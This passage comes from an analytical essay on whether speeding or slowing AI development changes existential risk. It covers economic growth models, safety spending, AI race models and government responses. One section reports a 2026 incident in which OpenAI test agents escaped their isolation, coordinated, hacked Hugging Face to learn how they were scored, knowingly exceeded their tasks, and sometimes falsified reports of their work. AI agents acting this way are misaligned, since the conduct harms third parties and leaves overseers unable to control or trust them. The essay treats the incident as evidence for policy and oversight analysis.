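If γ is exactly 1, a 1% increase in consumption is worth the same at every level of consumption. The hazard still falls because V keeps growing, but it falls too slowly for the area under its curve to be finite. If γ is below 1, the value of a 1% increase eventually grows as fast as the value of survival, and the hazard levels off above zero. The table applies the paper's formulas to several values of γ, with the simulation's other assumptions unchanged.

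| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, to about 0.1% a year after 1,000 years | Zero |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Above zero |
| 2 | Falls by about 0.7% a year | Above zero |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | Above zero |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once its people can afford to clean up. They take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economics literature.

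Long-term survival is possible at any discount rate, even one that gives distant generations little weight, provided that γ is above 1 and technology keeps growing exponentially. A permanent rise in the level of technology affects precaution in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate. In this model, making people richer can therefore lead to some of the precaution that philosophers hope to encourage by persuading them to care about the future.

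### A simulated path

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats the 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and a year of life today is worth four years of consumption. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today. It peaks at about 0.18% around 2049, when the planner first gives up consumption for safety, and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving forever from the present is about 65%.

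This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants to match a widely cited hazard of 0.1% a year and to put the peak at a convenient date. They also admit that the model has an unappealing feature, which is that the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. If the first sacrifices were especially effective, spending would begin while the hazard was still rising, and the long-run results would be the same.

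They then suppose that technology leaps ahead ten years today. The hazard jumps to about 0.12% a year, but the world skips a decade that would have carried a total risk of about 1.1%, so the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

All of that gain comes from skipping a decade in which the planner would have spent nothing on safety, but it depends on the planner spending on safety later. If nobody ever gave up consumption for safety, the hazard would keep rising by 2% a year and catastrophe would be certain, so skipping ten years would not improve the chance of surviving forever.

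The gain is also small enough that a modest amount of safety research could outweigh it. Someone who thinks ten more years of research would lower AI launch risk by more than 1.1 percentage points should still prefer the delay, even if it held back all other technology too.

The effect of wealth on safety is also slow. When the hazard peaks in 2049, people can consume only about 65% more than today, and the hazard then takes roughly 150 years to halve. If transformative AI arrives within the next two decades, ordinary growth will have done little to make people more cautious. AI might speed this up by making people richer much faster. At 10% growth, the hazard would eventually fall by 2% a year instead of 0.4%, but the most dangerous systems might arrive before most of the wealth does.

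### Expected wealth and risky experiments

Growth can also make people more cautious before it arrives, because civilisation's future is worth more to them if they expect to be much richer. An acceleration that people see coming therefore lowers the hazard at each level of technology, as well as shortening the time spent at that level.

In the simulation this second effect is limited, because V is already at about three-quarters of its ceiling when the planner starts spending. Even the prospect of unlimited wealth would lower the hazard at that point by only about a fifth. It could move the start of safety spending from 2049 to about 2039 at the earliest.

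Policy makes more difference when the danger comes from developing new technology. Without policy, acceleration lowers this transition risk only if ζ, which measures how steeply the yearly hazard rises with the speed of development, is below 1. Once the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed of development would double the risk at each level of technology without a policy response, but with the planner's response the risk falls by about a third. The limit drops to 3 if γ is 2 and to 2 if γ is 3, because a higher γ makes further cuts to consumption more painful.

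This result depends on one sacrifice protecting against several dangers at once. Suppose halving consumption halves the risk from whatever experiments are under way. Making two experiments safer then takes two periods of sacrifice if they run in turn, but only one if they run together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments. Safety equipment is different, because each laboratory needs its own. Testing AI systems seems closer to safety equipment, since every new system needs its own tests, so the higher limit on ζ probably doesn't apply to much of AI safety.

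### The authors' caveats

Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their conclusion is not an argument against regulation, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by making severe regulation come sooner. They also say their paper offers no support for opposing all large sacrifices for safety, a view one might read into Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). 2PM overlooks this when it tells business readers that "growth builds its own seatbelts", since the planner in the model has to choose safety and make everyone pay for it.

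Their second caveat concerns transition risk. Their model with policy tends to favour acceleration there, but they think other plausible models probably would not.

Their last caveat is that they assume the best policy, though they argue that slower technological development would be safer only if policy failures were severe and lasting.

In a version of the simulation adapted to include such a failure, governments do nothing until 2099 and then follow the best policy. The hazard reaches almost 0.5% a year by then, and the chance of survival, measured from the present, is about 60% instead of 65%.

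The effect of a ten-year leap in technology depends on what finally prompts governments to act. If they act because technology has reached a certain level, the leap also brings their action forward by ten years, and the chance of survival still rises by about 0.7 percentage points. If they act in 2099 regardless, people spend 75 years with more dangerous technology and no extra protection, and the chance of survival falls by about 1.6 percentage points. A long policy delay therefore makes acceleration harmful only if faster progress doesn't shorten the delay.

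### How much a planner would spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones reasons that if the danger is one or two decades away, spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how effectively it reduces the risk.

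He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Jones then builds a model in which AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average optimal spending is above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. All these calculations count only the benefits to people already alive.

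The March 2025 draft appears to overstate these shares, because it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption and would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only 0.6 years of consumption.

If one counts all ten years of cost, the same assumptions justify spending only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at 10%. The large figures therefore hold for someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate and expects the danger within a decade, but not at the 1% risk that Jones presents as a benchmark.

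The model also gives a pessimistic estimate of what small budgets can achieve, because it assumes that early safety spending is hardly more effective than spending hundreds of billions of dollars later. If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. For a 1% risk, that means removing 1/34,000 of the risk. A well-chosen research programme might do so even if returns diminished steeply for an enormous one. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

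Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for preventing catastrophes in general. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

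Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should therefore spend much more on prevention, based on the standard cost-benefit analysis they already use. They avoid relying on the value of future generations because that argument, taken seriously, would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would refuse to make them. They think a policy based on the interests of people alive today would reduce existential risk by almost as much. However, more than half of the risk in their calculation comes from AI, and they describe the AI estimates as the most speculative.

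### What the world spends

Estimates of actual spending are patchy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives more recent figures for individual funders. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and would direct about $350 million in 2026 if the second half of the year matched the first. Macroscopic planned to give $100 million in 2026, and SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

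Those three come to roughly half a billion dollars. The total leaves out other donors, governments and AI companies' own safety teams, and it may count some money twice if these funders support each other's projects. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, roughly 600 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) estimates in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that funding is more than a thousand times too small.

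Direct spending is also too narrow a measure of precaution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk as of 2020, but consider it far too low for their purposes. The estimate omits income that people forgo because of regulation, and projects that guard against smaller disasters as well. A law that kept a profitable but dangerous AI system off the market would count as precaution in their model but would not appear in any safety budget.

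Even with a generous allowance for such costs, the world probably spends much less on safety than it should, as Growiec and Prettner also concluded. But low spending doesn't by itself refute the case for acceleration, which depends on whether people take more precautions as they get richer. A society that spent a hundredth of the right amount could still double its spending whenever its income doubled.

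The recent growth in AI safety funding is poor evidence that greater wealth leads to more safety spending. Funding rose more than fiftyfold, from $9 million in 2017 to half a billion dollars in 2026, while nine years of economic growth at 2% a year would raise income by about a fifth. The two funding figures cover different things, but no plausible correction would reduce the increase to a fifth. Donors were probably reacting to progress in AI and to warnings about it. If so, a slowdown in AI could delay further safety spending even if the rest of the economy kept growing, and general economic growth would do little to speed it up.

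Competition can also weaken the link between wealth and safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that fear of falling behind a rival or being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology, no matter how much their people consume. A single planner for the whole world would have no rivals to fear, but a government with rivals may use its extra wealth to build dangerous technology faster, even if its citizens would pay a lot for safety.

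## How governments and the public have responded to AI progress

Safety funding has grown much faster than the economy, which suggests that donors respond to AI itself. Laws matter more than funding for the choice between speed and delay, because they also bind companies that would rather not slow down. An accident in July 2026 was roughly the kind that many people expect to make politicians act, and the months since offer some evidence of the effects of such an event.

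### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by having tens of thousands of AI agents try to break into practice software. Agents are copies of a model that work through a task without supervision, and OpenAI intended each one to have no access to the internet or to the others. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

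Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. In about 7% of the records the researchers checked, an agent had falsified part of its account of what it had done, though only on a small scale.

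The damage was limited. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Still, the agents had coordinated an attack that nobody ordered, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI had earlier warnings that nobody outside the company could see. One agent left a note for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests within days. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

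### What Washington did

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to demand answers and documents by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he drew on the METR and Redwood findings and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue despite knowing the agents were misbehaving. The outside researchers had not examined what OpenAI knew or when.

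Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) links the senators' questions to both the breach and the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. By then, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison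 for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The White House chose a much gentler response. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised four things:

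- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unexpected access to computer systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

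Trump also resisted calls to slow AI down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the AI Responsibility Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If courts agree with the plaintiffs, companies could face legal penalties for pausing together but not for racing each other.

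In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is also considering how to use existing liability law against AI companies.

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, though Trump can still veto what they pass. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), has support from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsor introduced it in June, before the breach. Sanders plans to revive his own bill when the new Congress meets in January.

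### Talks with China

By 26 September the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share methods of testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

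A warning channel could help even governments that refuse to slow down. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese government network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the breach as a deliberate attack. But two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

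Accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails without specifying them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and is the safer account to rely on. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

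The two governments have not announced any inspections or limits on training runs like those in the treaty that MIRI drafted. The talks might lead to such an agreement, but for now each side is trying to manage accidents while continuing to compete.

### Rules that were already on the way

Some of the measures that took effect after the breach would have done so anyway. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, had already set the date in August 2026 when the European Commission could begin enforcing rules for general-purpose models. That date happened to fall 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

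The EU was also loosening another part of the same law. The law's requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment came into force six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it too had been under way for months. It mainly concerns harms other than loss of control, so it probably has little effect on existential risk.

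In the United States, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. Both that act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires safety audits, were under way before July. Legislators had therefore started much of this work before the recent breaches that Crowell & Moring credit with helping to prompt a wave of state laws. The breaches may still have helped prompt later laws and the final votes on some earlier ones. California's laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, enacted in the autumn, probably began before the breach too, because legislators there normally have to introduce bills by February, although late amendments are common.

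The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, opened an investigation of AI companies. Axios reported in September, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the summer's breaches. Baker Botts presents the investigation as part of the pressure that followed the breaches. If Axios is right, the breaches didn't prompt the investigation, though they may have broadened it.

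International meetings are also scheduled in advance. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, days before the attack. Brookings (2026) traces the meeting to a commitment governments made in 2024.

### What voters objected to

AI became an important issue in the November elections. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so someone worried about electricity prices and someone worried about extinction could have given the same answer. The question also didn't cover what voters wanted Congress to do. A single poll taken after the breach can't show whether the breach changed anyone's mind.

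Votes on local measures are more informative about what people wanted. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres and says about 33 restrictive ones passed. (Crowell & Moring put the number that passed at more than 40.) Voters were mostly concerned about the local effects of AI's growth on utility bills, noise and infrastructure.

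These concerns could still affect the pace of AI. Restrictions in enough places would make computing power scarcer or more expensive, although companies might build elsewhere. Opposition to data centres can also help elect people with wider aims. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign around opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development. But a legislator elected because of anger about electricity prices could satisfy voters by making data centres pay for their own power, which would not reduce the danger of a launch.

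### Capability, harm or the calendar

The table shows when some of the main measures came, in days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and what seems to have prompted them.

| Measure | Date | Days after disclosure | New legal force? | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Before it | Yes | Capability |
| EU enforcement powers for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 12 | Yes | Date set in 2024 |
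| Hawley's inquiry | 9 September 2026 | 50 | No | Harm |
| US–China agreement on an incident channel | By 26 September 2026 | 67 | No | Unclear |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 70 | No | Harm and wider alarm |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 164 | Yes | Date set before the breach |

The measures in the table that most clearly followed harm are not legally binding. The strongest example of a government responding to AI capabilities came in June, before the breach. According to Fortune (2026), the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company to improve their security before allowing them back.

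The same month, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for reviewing the most advanced models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The system built on agreements the Commerce Department had reached with several developers in May. According to an analysis by EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. In August, the administration decided not to publish the framework for testing models.

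More capable AI therefore made officials in the same government both more worried about what the models could do and more determined not to lose the lead. In the terms used earlier, pace has both a positive and a negative effect on precaution, and these events can't show which is larger.

### How long a binding rule takes

By early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had not enacted any of the bills described above, but that isn't long for legislation. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025, nearly two years before it takes effect. The EU took longer. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, partly because of ChatGPT, and enforcement began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

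The export controls in June were much quicker because the law already gave officials the power to impose them. This supports Carlsmith's view that governments should build the capacity to halt development before they need it. If a government starts writing the law only after it sees signs of danger, it may still be debating the law when the next system is ready.

Long lags also help reconcile the assumption that precaution depends on the calendar with the assumption that it depends on AI progress. The first is approximately true over a few months. A six-month slowdown in AI would not have changed when enforcement began in Europe or New York, so the systems in use at that point would have been less advanced. The second is true over several years, because legislators would have had less reason to write the rules without something like ChatGPT. A short slowdown therefore gives existing plans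 time to take effect, but a long one might lead governments to make fewer plans.

The lag also matters if people respond only to harm. In the earlier alarm example, launch risk fell at a continuous rate of 2% a year before the alarm and 20% a year after it. If the faster rate instead begins two years after the alarm, and developers launch one year after the alarm at a risk of 20%, they launch before the response can reduce the risk. Delaying the launch by three years would allow two years of faster safety progress and cut the risk to about 13%. In the earlier example, where the response was immediate, the same delay cut it to 11% (20% × exp(−0.6)).

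### Whether these rules would make a catastrophe less likely

A review before release would probably have missed the July breach, because the model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The White House accord fits the incident better because its controls apply during training and cover models that unexpectedly gain access to systems. A team responsible for checking those controls might have connected the warnings that OpenAI missed in May. However, the companies will set the standards themselves, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring them.

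A rule requiring AI companies to apply the same monitoring to internal tests as to public products might have stopped the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Such a rule would be far less burdensome than a pause. It would reduce the risk from agents whose misconduct is easy to see, like those in July, which discussed their plans openly. It might do much less about a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

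The FRONTIER Act would go further, because its emergency powers cover development and internal use as well as release. But the Secretary of Commerce could use them only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents were attacking another company. An official with less information might not recognise a faster or better-hidden danger in time.

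Sanders and Casar's bill would most directly affect launch risk, since it would stop developers from training or deploying more dangerous systems. But during the pause, nobody could modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, which could rule out some safety experiments that researchers need to do on large models. Chen and colleagues' work on small models could probably continue, because those models should fall well below the threshold. As American law, the bill would not bind rival states.

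Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a proposal that lies between these two. On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait would give testers a fixed period with each new system, similar to the pause Bostrom recommends once AGI is available. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

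### Why one history cannot settle the cause

It is unclear whether the breach caused the accord. The accord came ten weeks after the breach and includes a promise to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems, which suggests a link. But during those weeks AI also kept improving, a researcher resigned in protest, company leaders began to ask for regulation and an election drew closer. Any of these might have led to a similar accord without the breach.

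Measuring the breach's effect would require knowing what governments would have done if AI had advanced as it did but the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, which nobody can observe. Comparing countries wouldn't help much, since legislators everywhere read about the same attack. A more promising approach would be to count the AI rules that legislators in many places proposed each week before July, and check whether the number rose above its existing trend afterward. Even a clear jump would only show that the breach changed the number of proposals, which may have little to do with how many became law or how well those laws work.

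In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the tests continued. In July, similar behaviour harmed another company and became public, and OpenAI locked away the model and delayed some of its training. This suggests that harm or publicity, rather than capability alone, led the company to act. The comparison is rough, because the behaviour in July was also far more serious.

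The public record also contains only the warnings that companies choose or are forced to disclose. The METR and Redwood researchers worked at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their writing and editing decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions. If companies face Senate investigations only when they disclose problems, the next company to notice its agents misbehaving may have good reason to keep quiet.

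## How AI firms and rival states respond to progress and to delay

Governments have so far left the pace of AI mostly to the companies that build it, and each company considers its rivals' pace when setting its own. A company that speeds up keeps most of the commercial benefit, while everyone shares the added danger. If it slows down, it bears most of the commercial loss, and its rivals may not slow down too. The effect of a slowdown on total risk therefore depends on whether it applies to one developer or all of them.

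### Why more competitors mean more danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

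In the model, AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that builds it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they race because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and that every firm would lose 500 in a catastrophe. Building AGI then has a positive expected value only if the chance that launching it causes a catastrophe is below one in six. If competition raises that risk to 25%, the winner expects to lose 50, but a firm that drops out while a rival launches at the same risk expects to lose 125. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would still rather win than let a rival win. This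 may be why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI and asking for rules that would also bind their competitors.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous, but above a critical number of firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on chips would therefore delay AGI in either case, but in an industry with few firms it would also make the launch riskier. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

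Gan's model of competing companies uses illustrative numbers to quantify the race. It covers the same period as the single-company model, ending when AI outperforms top experts.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
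| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all three, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The gap is so wide because a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the area under the hazard curve by at least 0.083, whereas a rule that served all three companies would require a reduction of only 0.0025. Almost all of the difference comes from each company's fear of losing the prize, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds.

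Gan assumed that three companies would race through the period in 18 months and then worked out how much they would have to care about winning to do so, so these figures don't measure how strong competition is. The model is more informative about how companies might respond to a safety rule. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because companies would take computing power away from customers and race faster.

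### Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race

One might expect rivals to hold back if the danger were great enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. If one deploys, the other receives a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

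leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out, which leaves

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, however, the leader gains only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The table is based on an 80% chance that the AGI is safe, a deployment cost of 10, and a payoff of zero for the follower.

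| Cost of catastrophe to each rival | Rivals deploy above | Leader gains above | The two together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change when the rivals deploy. It only widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

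A rival that thinks it is more careful than the other side has more reason to deploy first. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other side's only 70%. With D at 100, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to keep the other side from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others.

Two changes in the payoffs can make rivals wait again. One is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to give away part of its gains. If the follower's share is 40% in the first row of the table, or 49% in the second, rivals wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them together. At 50%, going first has no advantage. In the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a firm that cuts safety to improve its chance of winning likewise encourages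 its competitors to cut theirs.

The other change is to make the leader post a deposit. Tan proposes that the leader forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows, but calculates its size as if the leader would lose it only if the system is unsafe. That calculation gives 2D, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, the deposit would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, which is 40 instead of 200 in the first row.

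The catastrophe term cancels because Tan assumes that if one rival holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If the other instead waited even a year, safety research would continue, so the follower would face a lower risk than the leader and D would matter again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two firms that can respond to each other, and find that great danger slows the race. Each firm chooses how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard is zero while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle, and positive beyond that. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

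Suppose profits grow at a yearly rate a when both firms race, and at g × a when both keep pace with safety. If the hazard from racing is a constant λ, both firms do better by keeping pace when

λ > (1 − g) × a

If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, firms that care only about profit would hold back only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 10% a year. At 9%, they would race even if they trusted each other completely, although a catastrophe within eight years would be more likely than not.

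Two firms can both be better off keeping pace with each other, even though one may still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster and firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

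The two models probably describe different stages of a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the years in which developers improve their systems and have time to respond to each other. Tan's is closer to a final deployment that would leave the other side helpless. Tan, too, expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but warns that near the end monitoring could prompt the side that is behind to deploy an unsafe system before it loses.

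### When only one company stops

If one company pauses and its rivals continue, the first launch is delayed by less than the length of the pause. Suppose company A will launch transformative AI in 36 months, company B is four months behind, and company C is nine months behind. The risk from launching is 15% at month 36 and falls by 10% a year after that, whichever company launches. Company A now pauses for 12 months.

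| Response to A's pause | First launch | Delay | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B carries on as before | Month 40, by B | 4 months | 14.5% |
| B works 10% faster | Month 36.4, by B | Under 2 weeks | 15.0% |
| B works 20% faster | Month 33.3, by B | Launch comes 2.7 months earlier | 15.4% |
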